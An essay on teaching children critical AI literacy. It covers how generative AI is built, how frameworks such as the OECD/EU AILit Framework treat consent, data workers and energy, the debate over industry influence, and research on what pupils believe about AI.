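# Critical AI literacy for children: teaching pupils to question how generative AI is built

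## How generative AI is made, and what it means to question it

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to understand, use and judge AI. Critical AI literacy is the part that deals with who builds an AI system, what they build it from, and who gains and loses from it. In schools, AI literacy now mostly concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or sound from patterns learned in a large collection of examples. A ten-year-old who asks a chatbot why volcanoes erupt is using generative AI. Before that child can ask sensible questions about where the answer came from, the teacher needs a rough but accurate picture of how companies make a chatbot.

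### From collected text to an answer

A chatbot's developer first collects text by copying web pages automatically and in bulk (scraping) and adding books, encyclopaedia articles, forum threads, computer code and material licensed from publishers. It then deletes duplicates, spam and some of what it judges harmful. The rest is the training data, the examples from which the model learns patterns. For a large chatbot, this runs to trillions of words. Most of it began as somebody's work, such as a geologist's lecture notes, a travel writer's account of Etna or a volunteer's edit to an encyclopaedia. Few of those people wrote with a chatbot in mind, and pupils don't see their names. The links that many chatbots now show under an answer lead to pages that a search tool fetched after the pupil pressed enter, though they are easily mistaken for the training data.

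A pupil also cannot see what the collection lacks. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, point out that English-language and Western writing dominates the training data of the main models, and that formally published sources outweigh oral traditions. If a child's grandmother tells a story about the mountain behind her village, a chatbot's answer about the mountain will probably leave it out, and nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

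The next step is training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it fits its examples. The model is a very large formula with billions of these numbers, which start out more or less random. Software cuts the text into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and feeds in a passage without its ending, such as "Magma rises because it is less dense than the surrounding". The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "rock" 2 per cent. The real next word is "rock", so the software works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number would have raised that 2 per cent, and shifts each one a little in the direction that would. It is trying to reduce the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, which is about 3.9 at 2 per cent and about 0.1 at 90 per cent. The software repeats this process for trillions of tokens, in large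 batches.

The result is a model that can plausibly continue almost any text. To write, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and predicts again. Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. The model does not store web pages as files, though it can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, especially one that occurred many times in the training data. Lund and Teel contrast older information systems, which retrieve what somebody wrote, with chatbots, which produce a new account that reflects the most common and most authoritative voices in their examples. At this stage, engineers supply the method, and chip makers and power companies supply the hardware and electricity. Engineers can print out every number in the model, but the numbers are not labelled with concepts such as "volcano", and Lund and Teel note that even most of the experts who design these systems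 do not fully know how they work.

(Picture generators usually learn by a different exercise, in which the model practises restoring images that software has covered with random noise. They depend just as heavily on other people's pictures and captions.)

A model that has only been through this stage makes a poor chatbot. Given "Why do volcanoes erupt?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To correct this, companies use data workers, people paid to label, rank, write or moderate material for AI systems. They write good answers to thousands of sample requests, and engineers train the model on those answers. Workers then compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns from their choices to score answers roughly as they would, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to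 give answers that score well. Other workers label cruel, sexual or violent text so that filters can recognise it. Developers now use other AI systems for part of the rating, and they can often check mathematics and coding answers automatically, but people still write the rules and supply many of the judgements. Much of what a pupil experiences as the chatbot's character, such as its patience or its refusal to explain how to build a weapon, comes from this later training. The pupil cannot see who rated the answers, what instructions they followed or what they earned.

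The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model each time somebody sends a question. For most chatbots, this happens in a data centre, a building full of computers on which companies train and run models. The company's software adds standing instructions to the pupil's question, normally out of the pupil's sight, and sends everything to the chips. The chips run the model about once for each token of the reply, so a 200-word answer takes roughly 270 runs. Power stations supply electricity for the chips and cooling, many sites also use water, and the surrounding areas provide land and a share of the local grid. Children can't see any of this from the text box where they type.

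*Emergent Technology, Emergent Critique* (Ojeda-Ramirez, Durall Gazulla and Peppler, 2026) describes a Californian project in which three high-school students and their teachers designed lessons about generative AI together. One student, called Klaus in the paper, said that a person new to AI "probably didn't also know that it used up that much water". *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026), a study of how children reason about AI's environmental impact, notes that lessons on the social effects of AI have mostly dealt with fairness and bias, and argues for adding energy, water and infrastructure.

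In practice, companies don't go through the four steps just once, in order. They go back to collect more data, retrain the model and repeat the ranking. Some also use conversations with the finished chatbot as new training data, unless the account settings or a school's contract prevent it, so the child's volcano question can become training data too.

### Two questions about the same chatbot

Suppose two children in the same class use a chatbot for homework. The first wonders, "How can I word my question so that I get an answer I understand?" The second wonders, "Whose writing did it learn about volcanoes from, and did anyone ask them?"

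The first question belongs to functional literacy, the ability to use a thing well, and the child can make progress on it by experimenting. The second belongs to critical literacy, and even a year of daily chatbot use would not bring the child closer to an answer. Asking the chatbot does not settle it either, because the model contains no list of the people whose work went into it and would generate a plausible reply the same way it generates any other. Somebody has to teach the child the background or help them look it up.

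Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, built a classification on this distinction because researchers were using one term for very different activities. Under the label "AI literacy" they found kindergarten children playing with social robots, and also undergraduates practising how to phrase instructions to ChatGPT. They searched two research databases, followed up citations, and ended with 124 studies, nearly all of them from between 2020 and July 2024. They then sorted the studies by what each one took literacy to be for:

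- functional literacy prepares learners to work with AI, for example in a job that uses it;
- critical literacy prepares them to judge AI as informed citizens, for example when a country debates how to regulate it;
- indirectly beneficial literacy serves some other end, such as a livelier interest in science.

They also sorted the studies by how each one presented AI. A course with a technical-detail view teaches how an algorithm learns from labelled examples. One with a tool view teaches pupils to use ChatGPT effectively without explaining how it works, and one with a sociocultural view might teach why facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. A course can combine several views.

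The studies most often combined a technical view of AI with a functional aim. Of the 88 studies with a functional aim, 63 taught technical detail. The findings for schools were fairly encouraging, though. The largest single group, 34 studies, consisted of school curricula that taught how AI works and then used that to explain its effects on society, almost always with a critical aim. Ten more school studies taught ethics alone, usually with little about how AI works. More studies treated AI only as a tool once chatbots became widely available. Of the 22 that did so, 19 appeared in the first seven months of 2024, and most of the 22 concerned students beyond school age.

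In mid-2024 there was plenty of research on critical lessons about older kinds of AI, such as face recognition, but little on critical lessons about chatbots. In five studies with middle-school pupils, researchers demonstrated an AI tool instead of letting the pupils use it. Some showed ChatGPT making obvious mistakes and led a discussion of the causes and the consequences for society. (ChatGPT's terms at the time excluded children under 13.) Two other teams had designed materials for teaching critical literacy about AI tools, a card activity and a set of ethics modules, but neither had yet tried them in an educational setting.

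Gu and Ericson counted research published in English rather than classroom practice, and they did not judge whether the lessons worked. They also coded studies by their stated aims, which did not always match what was taught. Six of the twelve school courses devoted almost entirely to machine learning had a stated critical or empowering purpose. The creators of one platform, LearningML, wanted to educate critically thinking citizens but taught only algorithms. Osnat Atias and Areej Mawasi found the same mismatch in their review of programmes for young people up to 2023. According to Technion's *How Do We Teach Children and Teens About AI?*, a summary of their review, activities labelled "critical" still mostly taught the functional side. If that is right, Gu and Ericson's count of studies with a critical aim overstates the amount of critical teaching.

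### What "critical" means

The most widely cited definition of AI literacy comes from Duri Long and Brian Magerko, who in 2020 described it as a set of competencies: evaluating AI technologies critically, communicating and collaborating with AI, and using it as a tool at home, online and at work. This definition already includes critical evaluation, which raises the question of why a separate term, "critical AI literacy", is needed.

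The word "critical" has two senses in this context. The educator Maha Bali, quoted in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024), distinguishes critical thinking, which is scepticism and questioning, from critical pedagogy, which is concerned with the inequalities that a technology may worsen, reproduce or create. Much of the research that uses the term means the first. In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) gave 44 university students a chatbot that required them to accept or adapt each suggestion and write down why. Lee and Yu drew eight criteria from those reasons: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, personal fit, practicality, creativity, ethics and bias. The list would be useful in a classroom, but all eight criteria apply to the text on the screen, so a student could use every one without asking who wrote the training data or where the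 computers are.

In the second sense, questioning AI means examining who designs AI systems, which values the systems reflect and whom they affect, as *Grillz on a hijabi* (2025) describes it. This includes the questions about authors, data workers and data centres. Velander, Otero and Milrad (2024), in *What is critical (about) AI literacy?*, found that general definitions of AI literacy often don't go this far. Most include understanding the ethical implications of AI, but few show how that understanding would help anyone examine AI critically or imagine a different way of doing things.

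Hendrick, in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, doubts that the term is worth keeping. He complains that so loose a concept "can accommodate any agenda", and traces it back through the media, digital and data literacies of earlier decades. This is a fair criticism of the umbrella term, and Gu and Ericson make a milder version of it when they ask researchers to specify which kind of literacy they mean. It applies less to a lesson with a definite subject, such as who labels data.

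### Where the critical strand came from

Hendrick is suspicious of this ancestry, but it does explain the second sense. Accounts of it usually start with Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught peasant labourers to read and published *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* around 1970. Freire objected to what he called the "banking" model, in which a teacher deposits knowledge in passive students. He wanted people learning to read to also discuss the conditions they lived in, name what was wrong with them and work to change them.

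Media educators extended critical literacy from print to broadcasting. According to Lund and Teel, Len Masterman held that pupils had to examine the institutions, money and assumptions behind programmes, as well as understand and make them. A critical AI lesson can take the same approach to chatbots. Critical data literacy added a concern with where data come from. In *Critical data and Artificial Intelligence literacies in academic practice*, Atenas, Picasso and colleagues (2026) argue that much discussion of AI in universities neglects the provenance, ethics and reliability of the data it relies on. The distinction between functional and critical literacy also predates chatbots. Gu and Ericson took it from Stuart Selber, who divided digital literacy into functional, critical and rhetorical kinds (rhetorical literacy is the ability to express oneself with digital tools), and from Sylvia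 Scribner, who in 1984 described literacy as adaptation, as power and as a "state of grace".

Lund and Teel apply Freire's objection to AI literacy. They think that most teaching produces consumers, who judge a chatbot's output competently and act on it, when it could produce agents, who understand how a company made the system and can take some part in governing it. On their account, even an expert user is a consumer if they only ever treat AI as a productivity tool. They support the charge with four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and jointly the European Commission and the OECD. They judged the last of these, the AILit Framework for schools, from a 2025 description, before its final text came out in June 2026. They found that all four cover how to operate AI, check its outputs and use it responsibly, but that none gives substantial treatment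 to the politics of training data. They blame this on self-interest, since the institutions that write AI curricula are, they say, typically the ones that build AI. Their examples fit that explanation badly, because none of the four frameworks was published by a chatbot company, and Lund and Teel grant that Penn State's pays explicit attention to equity, labour and democracy. Their observation about what the frameworks cover may still hold even if self-interest isn't the reason.

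The fullest attempt to define critical AI literacy for children is a scoping review (a survey that maps the research on a topic) by Annemiek Veldhuis, Priscilla Lo, Sadhbh Kenny and Alissa Antle, published in the *International Journal of Child-Computer Interaction* in March 2025. Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues describe the review as giving critical AI literacy four connected dimensions: disrupting the commonplace, or questioning what people take for granted about AI in everyday life; considering multiple viewpoints, including those of marginalised communities; focusing on the sociopolitical, which means power, inequality and institutions; and taking action. Lee and Yu describe the review's learning objectives, which they group as analysing, evaluating and creating. The two descriptions seem compatible, since the dimensions cover what pupils attend to and the objectives cover what they do with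 it.

In the volcano homework, the first dimension might simply mean noticing that the answer had authors. A class reaches the second when it asks whose account of the mountain is missing, and the third when it asks who earns money from the chatbot and who did the ranking. Action can take many forms. In the Californian project, Klaus and a social studies teacher turned the group's debates, on subjects such as data centres and AI art, into small discussions for a new unit, in which part of the class argued while the rest watched. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Kenny, Antle and colleagues, 2025) describes how six young people aged 14 to 17 spent two hours reimagining AI for other societies. Both groups were tiny, and nearly all the participants were older than primary or lower secondary pupils.

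Younger children can start with smaller questions. *Raising Thoughtful Kids in an AI World* (Gallagher, 2026) draws on a ten-year review of 30 studies with children aged 5 to 18 and offers parents questions to ask at home: "Why did YouTube recommend that video, and who benefits if you watch it?", "Which ideas are missing from the chatbot's answer?" and "If you could design an AI for kids, what would it do?"

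## Deciding what pupils should learn at each age

A school that wants to teach about consent, labour and environmental cost has to decide what pupils should learn about each at seven and what can wait until thirteen. Published frameworks help more with some of these topics than others. The most detailed is the AILit Framework, formally the OECD / European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). The European Commission launched it on 18 June 2026 with the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the PISA school tests. The framework includes a separate competence on energy, treats copyright mainly as a question about an AI tool's output, and mentions data workers only in the background knowledge.

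The OECD / European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the framework, says that the framework is non-binding and that schools are expected to adapt it, and encourages teachers to choose what to emphasise. The framework will still be influential, partly because it feeds into the 2029 round of PISA, the first to assess media and AI literacy.

### What the AILit Framework covers

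The framework has 19 competences in four domains. In "Engage with AI" (seven competences), pupils learn to notice AI and to judge its outputs and effects. In "Create with AI" (four), they learn to make things with it. In "Manage AI" (four), they learn to divide work between people and software, and in "Shape AI" (four), they learn to examine how systems work and improve them. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* also gives a total of 19. The May 2025 draft had 22, according to a summary from the MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority.

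Each competence has three learner expectations, which set out what pupils should know or do at basic, intermediate and advanced level. Each expectation has a classroom scenario, making 57 of each in total. Seventeen numbered knowledge statements list the facts behind the competences, and each competence refers to one or more of them. A busy teacher will plan from the expectations and scenarios, so a subject that appears only in a knowledge statement is easy to miss.

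Environmental impact is the best-covered topic. Engage 5, "Compare how AI systems consume energy and natural resources", is the only competence wholly about it. At basic level, pupils list the classroom devices that need charging and cooling, and learn that AI systems also need electricity and hardware. At intermediate level, they make an article, podcast or video comparing the energy used to train a large model with a household's energy use. At advanced level, they research how data centres affect different communities and look for policies that would help. The sequence is sensible, but no expectation has pupils compare one AI system with another, despite the competence's title. The household scenario also leaves out inference, the computation pupils themselves trigger when they use a model.

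The subject is also confined to Engage 5. No other competence cites knowledge statement 1.5, on energy, minerals and water. Under Manage 1, pupils decide whether AI suits a task, which would be a natural place to consider the resources it uses. A box in the German edition recommends that users ask whether there is an alternative that uses fewer resources. But the scenarios for Manage 1 deal with matching tools to tasks, human judgement and school rules. In an advanced scenario under Engage 7, pupils weigh the predictive power of AI that analyses climate data against its lack of transparency, but they don't consider the electricity it uses.

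Consent is harder to find. Create 4 covers "content authenticity and intellectual property". At the basic level, pupils are expected to know that AI-generated content may copy protected work, and to recognise what that means for the people who made the original. In the scenarios, they discuss AI-generated music that imitates a famous artist, compare AI-generated poems with original ones, and debate who deserves credit for a picture. In a similar basic scenario under Engage 7, pupils look for recognisable features of artists' work in AI-generated examples. All of these start from the finished output, so a class could do them well without ever discussing how a company had copied the work to train a model. Only knowledge statement 2.2 covers that directly, with the point that training data may include copyright-protected material and data "obtained in unethical or nonconsensual ways".

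The interactive version on the AILit Framework website links Create 4 to statement 2.2, but the PDF links it to statement 1.4, which is about there being many types of AI system. This looks like a layout error, because the PDF prints the same line of knowledge, skills and attitudes under Create 4 as under Create 2. The PDF cites 2.2 only under Shape 3, on designing AI systems with attention to data, and this is the only place where it points to consent. In the basic scenario there, small groups plan a tool that sorts recycling and "decide what data they could collect on the internet" to train it. The teacher then leads a discussion of which data would make the tool accurate. Pupils therefore rehearse scraping, but the scenario doesn't require them or the teacher to ask whose photographs they would be using.

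Data workers get the weakest coverage, although Statement 2.1 clearly describes people who "collect, manage, evaluate and label data and moderate harmful content" under labour practices shaped by unequal global conditions. Two competences cite the statement, Engage 6 on bias and Shape 1 on how a system is meant to work, but neither they nor the other 17 have an expectation or scenario that mentions people who label, rank or moderate. Some come close. An advanced expectation under Engage 1 includes "workers", but as people whose beliefs AI may influence. Under Shape 2, pupils may use "human reviews" to judge an AI system, though the accompanying scenario is about a word puzzle. An advanced scenario under Manage 2 mentions content moderation, but as an example of a task for AI.

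Of the 19 competences, one deals with energy and one with copyright, and a teacher can meet every expectation at every level without telling a class that data workers exist. Lund and Teel's complaint about the neglected politics of training data is partly out of date, because the final version includes the relevant facts, though that version gives pupils little to do with them.

A teacher can fix much of this by adding questions to the existing scenarios. In the recycling activity, each group can say who took the photographs it wants and how it would ask the photographers. In an intermediate scenario under Shape 3, pupils sort animals into groups and then meet one that doesn't fit. The teacher can add that people are paid to do this kind of sorting for AI companies, and ask what instructions those workers would need. Neither addition requires extra equipment or a new unit, but someone has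 to write it into the plan because the framework's wording won't prompt it. Teachers should also add these questions to the framework's longer example activities.

### How other frameworks and curricula compare

UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for students has twelve competencies, one for each of four strands (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, techniques and applications, and system design) at each of three levels, called understand, apply and create. None of the titles is about authors' consent, data workers or energy, though the first ethics competency includes the effect of AI on climate change.

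AI4K12, a project that American computer scientists and computing teachers began in 2018, organises the subject into "Five Big Ideas": perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. It is mainly a guide to how AI works, and it predates ChatGPT. Under "learning", pupils make their own labelled datasets, which gives a teacher an obvious opportunity to discuss the human labour involved in building AI.

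The AILit Framework lists both among its sources. Neither is a scheme of lessons. Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lessons for schools in England, comes closer with *Using AI and digital tools responsibly*, a set of six lessons for Year 8 (ages 12 to 13). They introduce AI and digital tools, then cover environmental impacts, chatbots and digital boundaries, bias, online behaviour, and being a critical user. One lesson in six is a large share for the environment by the standards of these documents, though teachers should check any figures in it against current ones. No lesson title mentions consent or data workers. The lesson on bias is probably the best place to add data workers.

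England's statutory computing curriculum dates from 2013 and does not mention AI. The government is replacing it with a new curriculum, due to be taught from September 2028. The plans it announced in November 2025 include a broader computing GCSE and more teaching about misinformation, but these leave open whether pupils will learn how companies build generative AI. Until the new curriculum takes effect, schools in England can teach all three subjects, but the statutory curriculum does not require them to.

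China has gone further in setting out what pupils should learn at each stage. In *How Does China Define AI Literacy for Students*, David Ross, who writes about project-based learning, compares the country's main documents using machine translations reviewed by Chinese colleagues. The 2022 national standards for information technology include a module called "AI and Smart Society" for grades 7 to 9, when pupils are about 12 to 15. Pupils first experience AI, then learn the principles behind it, then examine ethical and safety problems. They also compare results with and without AI. Guidelines from 2025 extend AI education from primary to upper secondary school and organise it around knowledge, skills, thinking and values. Pupils should be able to explain why they chose a tool and show how they revised what it produced. According to Ross, these documents also explicitly promote socialist values,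 such as patriotism and harmony. His summary includes responsibility and independent judgement but doesn't mention data workers or energy.

Despite the number of Chinese documents, a Reuters investigation in November 2026 reported "little consensus" in China on what AI literacy means. Ross wrote his comparison after that investigation. When his colleagues objected that several frameworks exist, he agreed but said that having frameworks is different from having a consensus.

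Government schools in the United Arab Emirates have taught AI as a subject from kindergarten to grade 12 since the 2025–26 school year. The curriculum's seven areas are foundational concepts, data and algorithms, software use, ethical awareness, real-world applications, innovation and project design, and policies and community engagement. None of the three subjects has its own area, though a teacher could fit any of them under ethical awareness or policies and community engagement.

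| Framework or curriculum | Pupils | Consent and copyright | Data workers | Energy, water and materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILit Framework, 2026 | Primary and secondary; three levels, no fixed ages | Competence on copyright (Create 4); missing consent only in statement 2.2 | Statement 2.1 only | Own competence (Engage 5), three levels |
| UNESCO student framework, 2024 | School pupils; three levels, no fixed ages | No competency of its own; ethics strand is nearest | No competency of its own | Climate change, within the first ethics competency |
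| AI4K12 Five Big Ideas | About 5 to 18, in four grade bands | No idea of its own; "societal impact" is nearest | No idea of its own; pupils label data themselves | No idea of its own |
| Oak National Academy, Year 8 unit | 12 to 13 | No lesson title | No lesson title | One lesson of six |
| England's computing curriculum, 2013 text | 5 to 16 | Nothing about AI | Nothing about AI | Nothing about AI; replacement due September 2028 |
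| China, 2022 standards and 2025 guidelines | AI module at about 12 to 15; guidelines from primary upwards | General ethics and responsibility | Absent from Ross's summary | Absent from Ross's summary |
| United Arab Emirates, since 2025–26 | Kindergarten to grade 12 | Could fit under "ethical awareness" | No area of its own | No area of its own |

None of these seven frameworks gives data workers a heading. Headings are weak evidence of what happens in classrooms, since a good lesson on bias might spend half its time on the people who label data, but they do affect what teachers put on a timetable. The reason for the omission may be that the frameworks mostly treat pupils as people who use AI or make things with it. Such pupils can credit an artist or decide that a task doesn't need a chatbot, but they can do much less about the pay of a contractor's employee in another country, so the subject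 is hard to turn into a competence. If that is the reason, it's a poor one, because schools teach plenty of things, such as where cotton comes from, that children can understand long before they can influence them.

### Choosing content for ages 6 to 15

The AILit Framework doesn't assign ages to its three levels, because pupils start with different knowledge and experience of AI. A teacher should therefore not assume that "basic" means "for the youngest". The basic scenario for Shape 1 has pupils review model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and limitations. Few seven-year-olds could read one, though the basic scenario for Engage 5, listing devices that need charging, would suit them well.

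Published frameworks therefore largely leave schools to decide what pupils should learn at each age. The outcomes below are one way to do this. Young children start with something they can see or do. Pupils then learn about the chain of events behind an AI tool, and take up arguments about evidence and fairness once they can follow more than one side. Each outcome is specific enough for a teacher to tell whether a pupil has achieved it.

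| Age | Consent | Labour | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | Say that an AI picture tool learned from pictures people made, and that it is fair to ask before using someone's picture | Sort and label a set of pictures, and say that some people do this as a job to help build AI | Name things in the classroom that need electricity, and say that a chatbot needs computers elsewhere that use it too |
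| 9–11 | Explain how a drawing posted online could become training data without anyone asking the artist | Describe two jobs that data workers do, and explain why two careful people might label the same thing differently | Trace a question from a tablet to a data centre and back, and say what the electricity and water are for |
| 12–15 | In a real dispute, set out what the creator and the company each want, and separate what is legal from what seems fair | Use evidence to explain how an AI company, a contractor and a data worker are connected, and who sets the pay and conditions | Test a claim about AI's energy or water use by asking what it counts and what it leaves out |

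In the consent column, the youngest children begin with their own work. A six-year-old who has had a drawing copied already has views about asking first, so the teacher only has to add that AI picture tools learned from people's pictures too, and doesn't need the word "copyright" yet. The difficult idea for 9- to 11-year-olds is that people may not be free to use something just because everyone can see it. The imitation-music scenario from Create 4 works at this age if the teacher traces the music back to the original recordings. Older pupils can learn that a use may be legal but seem unfair, or illegal but seem fair, and that courts in different countries may disagree.

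Lessons about the labour behind AI can progress in a similar way, but the teacher has to be more careful about what to leave out. Sorting picture cards is enough for the youngest group. The middle group can label the same cards separately and compare results to learn that the job involves judgement. For example, they may disagree about whether to label a tomato "fruit" or "vegetable". Data work also includes moderating violent or sexual material, which doesn't belong in a lesson for seven-year-olds, but a teacher can mention it to older pupils without showing or describing any.

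Engage 5 provides most of the environmental column, and its three levels happen to fit the three age bands quite well. The outcome for 12- to 15-year-olds differs from the advanced scenario, in which pupils identify policies that promote responsible AI. That is hard to do sensibly before they can tell whether a figure refers to one question, one model or the whole industry, so they should learn to check this first. They can use the same skill in geography and science.

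Schools should treat the ages as a starting point. A class of 13-year-olds who have never discussed where training data comes from should begin with the 9–11 outcome, which may take only part of a lesson. At one lesson for each outcome, the plan takes nine lessons over about nine years, and the computing teacher needn't teach them all. Consent fits well in art lessons, and the supply of labour and electricity fits well in geography.

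Most of these lessons also don't require pupils to use a chatbot, which matters because many services set minimum ages. Chinese guidance from 2025 bars primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own. The AILit framework includes offline activities for similar practical reasons, and pupils aged 6 to 8 can achieve every outcome in the table with cards, pencils and a plug socket.

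### Who writes the frameworks

The gaps in these documents matter more because some people, particularly teachers' unions, do not trust those who wrote them. The dispute centres on CodeAI, an American non-profit until recently called Code.org, whose large donors have long included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The OECD / European Union's German edition credits seven CodeAI staff with work on project management, research, drafting and the feedback process. The European Commission contributed money and expertise. Most of the expert group came from universities, public bodies and non-profits. One member, Tara Nattrass, worked for the computer manufacturer Lenovo and took part until March 2025.

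The paper also cites industry sources. It cites Microsoft when describing generative and predictive AI, and a survey by Google and the youth agency Livity for the figure that 88 per cent of Europeans aged 13 to 15 use AI tools at least a few times a week for learning and creative tasks. Google sells AI products to schools and has an interest in showing that children already use them, though citing these sources is not a serious fault.

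Education International, the worldwide federation of teachers' unions, published the sharpest criticism in September 2026. In *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds*, Susan Robertson of Cambridge and Michele Martini of Naples ask whether such frameworks protect pupils or mainly promote more AI use, which would "feed the machine with more and more data traces". For their study, *Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, they used software to map which words occur in UNESCO's frameworks for students and teachers and in the joint OECD and Commission framework, and how those words connect. They conclude that the frameworks present pupils as partners in a feedback loop with AI, reduce teachers to monitoring, and obscure questions of critical engagement. They direct the charge in their title especially at the OECD and Commission text. By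 extraction they mean, roughly, that companies gain data from pupils' use of their systems.

The framework's defenders point to the consultation. When the draft came out, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, promised on the framework's website that feedback would make the competences more useful to different education systems (*New AI Literacy Framework to Equip Youth in an Age of AI*). More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries responded. Teachers made up 41 per cent of survey respondents, while young people, union representatives and parents made up no more than 6 per cent each. The PISA Governing Board, on which participating governments have seats, approved the text for the OECD in April 2026. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, on the same website, Hillary Rowe (2026) defends the final version, writing that it puts more weight on reflection and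 self-regulation, builds ethics into every domain, and recognises that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice.

The final text supports some of that. Avoiding AI is an option in an intermediate expectation under Create 4, and under Manage 2 advanced pupils debate whether a task should involve AI at all. The authors also warn against adding AI to teachers' duties without giving them time and training, and they defend teachers' professional autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with reducing them to monitors. Rowe's claim about ethics lists fairness and environmental impact, but not labour. It is true of fairness but much weaker for environmental impact, because the statement on resources belongs to a single competence.

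Robertson and Martini's strongest charge, that the purpose is to get pupils generating data for AI companies, does not fit the final version well. If it were true, many of the scenarios should involve pupils using chatbots. On a strict reading, only five of the 57 have pupils generate something with an AI tool: an image on a theme, materials for a new school club, an interactive light display, a product made with and without AI, and a public awareness campaign. Several more imply it. In most of the rest, pupils sort, discuss, debate or examine examples that the teacher supplies. Word-mapping is a reasonable way to find out which ideas dominate a document, but it can't show how many lessons would have children use a chatbot. The expectations under "Create with AI" do promote use, and a school that taught only that domain would come closer to what the critics describe.

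Their wider worry has a basis outside the framework. In November 2026, Education International's *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) reported that American unions had criticised Google for reportedly requiring schools to adopt its AI tools if they wanted to keep using its search and education services. A teacher who has read that will not be reassured to learn that the industry donates to the organisation that helped draft the AI literacy framework.

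It is harder to establish whether those donations affected what pupils will learn. The omission of data workers looks suspicious, because their low pay and distressing work embarrass AI companies. But electricity use and copyright lawsuits embarrass them too, and the framework has competences on both. Someone censoring it for the industry would probably have removed those first. A subtler influence is possible. Create 4 concentrates on what pupils and artists do with AI outputs, which is more comfortable for a company than asking how it obtained its training data, and the household-energy scenario leaves corporate decisions to the advanced level. But curriculum writers might choose the same emphasis without any industry influence, since they look for things that pupils can practise. We can't tell from the published text which explanation is right. Earlier drafts with the editors' comments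 might help, and the OECD and the Commission would lose little by releasing them.

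## Joining technical lessons to critical questions

To explain how a drawing posted online becomes training data, a pupil needs to know that a model learns from examples. Much of what pupils should learn about consent, labour and energy depends on technical facts like this, so course designers have to decide how many to teach, and when. They could teach the technology before the ethics, or combine the two in every lesson. They could have pupils build a model and question it as they go, or test a company's model. They could also leave out the technology and just discuss the issues. Researchers have tried versions of all these approaches, usually with small groups and with bias as the main subject.

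### What pupils believe beforehand

Many primary pupils think AI means robots. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026), in *What Do Children Think About AI?*, surveyed 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus between November 2023 and April 2024. Of these, 58.1 per cent had heard of AI and 41.9 per cent said they knew what it was. Asked to define it, 50 mentioned robots, 29 mentioned digital devices such as phones and vacuum cleaners, and 68 wrote that they didn't know. Sixteen thought AI was the skill of using a computer or the internet. When shown eight pictures and asked which were AI, 199 pupils chose a robot, 172 chose a chatbot and 42 chose a landline phone.

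Only seven pupils mentioned that people develop AI, and none of the themes in the pupils' definitions concerned the examples it learns from. A child who imagines AI as a clever robot has little reason to wonder whose drawings were used to train it. The survey is limited because only seven of the 180 invited schools took part, and the questions were about what AI is, not how people make it. Pupils today may also mention chatbots more often. In five minutes, a teacher can find out how a class pictures AI by asking pupils to draw it and label the parts.

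Finnish pupils had similar gaps. Vartiainen, Kahila and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing children's understanding of algorithmic biases in and with text-to-image generative AI*, asked fourth- and seventh-graders (roughly 10 and 13 years old) to imagine a picture generator that drew only boys for a football poster, and to explain why. Of the 196 who answered, 76 gave no explanation, 70 blamed people's attitudes and only 14 mentioned the training data. Another 26 wrote as though the AI had opinions, like the fourth-grader who answered "Because it [AI] doesn't like girls." The researchers point out that such wording doesn't prove children think AI is alive. They may have no better way to put it.

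Two other misconceptions matter for critical lessons. *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which some learners thought that a model stores its training data and searches it for every answer, and others thought that programmers wrote every behaviour by hand. Pupils with the first idea will expect a chatbot to be able to identify whose page it used, while those with the second will think it doesn't need other people's work.

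### Technology first, or both together

Teaching the technology first comes naturally to a computing teacher and gives the class something definite to discuss, but it means the ethics gets cut if time runs out. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) includes a 90-minute lesson, for high-school age and up, in which groups of two or three train a language model on paper. They count which word follows which on a printed page, then use the counts to write new sentences. This shows very well that training means finding patterns in text. At the end, participants discuss how the workshop has changed the way they think about language models and will use them. When there are 30 minutes to spare, the creators often add another technical lesson, on how a model picks among likely words. The outline has no step for asking who wrote the printed pages.

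Some AI courses do not cover ethics. Gu and Ericson found that researchers called purely technical machine-learning courses "AI literacy" in schools, including primary schools, but almost never at universities.

Vartiainen and her team also taught the technology first, but kept a whole session for ethics. In spring 2023 they worked with 209 pupils in 12 classes, for three sessions of one and a half to two hours each, usually about a week apart. In the first two sessions, small groups trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures or sounds into categories, and built apps around them, such as one that recognised dog breeds. In the third, the researchers explained how companies scrape captioned pictures from the web, including Instagram posts with their hashtags. They showed that Midjourney, a picture generator, drew government leaders as elderly white men and classroom teachers as young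 white women. The groups then looked for other biases themselves. About a week later, pupils answered the football question again, with video gamers in place of footballers.

The share of pupils who attributed the bias to how people had trained the AI rose from 7.1 to 43.8 per cent, and the effect was about the same size in both year groups. That is a large change for about five hours of teaching. But the study had no control group, and the test question closely resembled the demonstration. The marking was also generous in places. One of the researchers' examples of a top-category answer, "It's called bias and it's unfair to girls", names the problem without explaining it.

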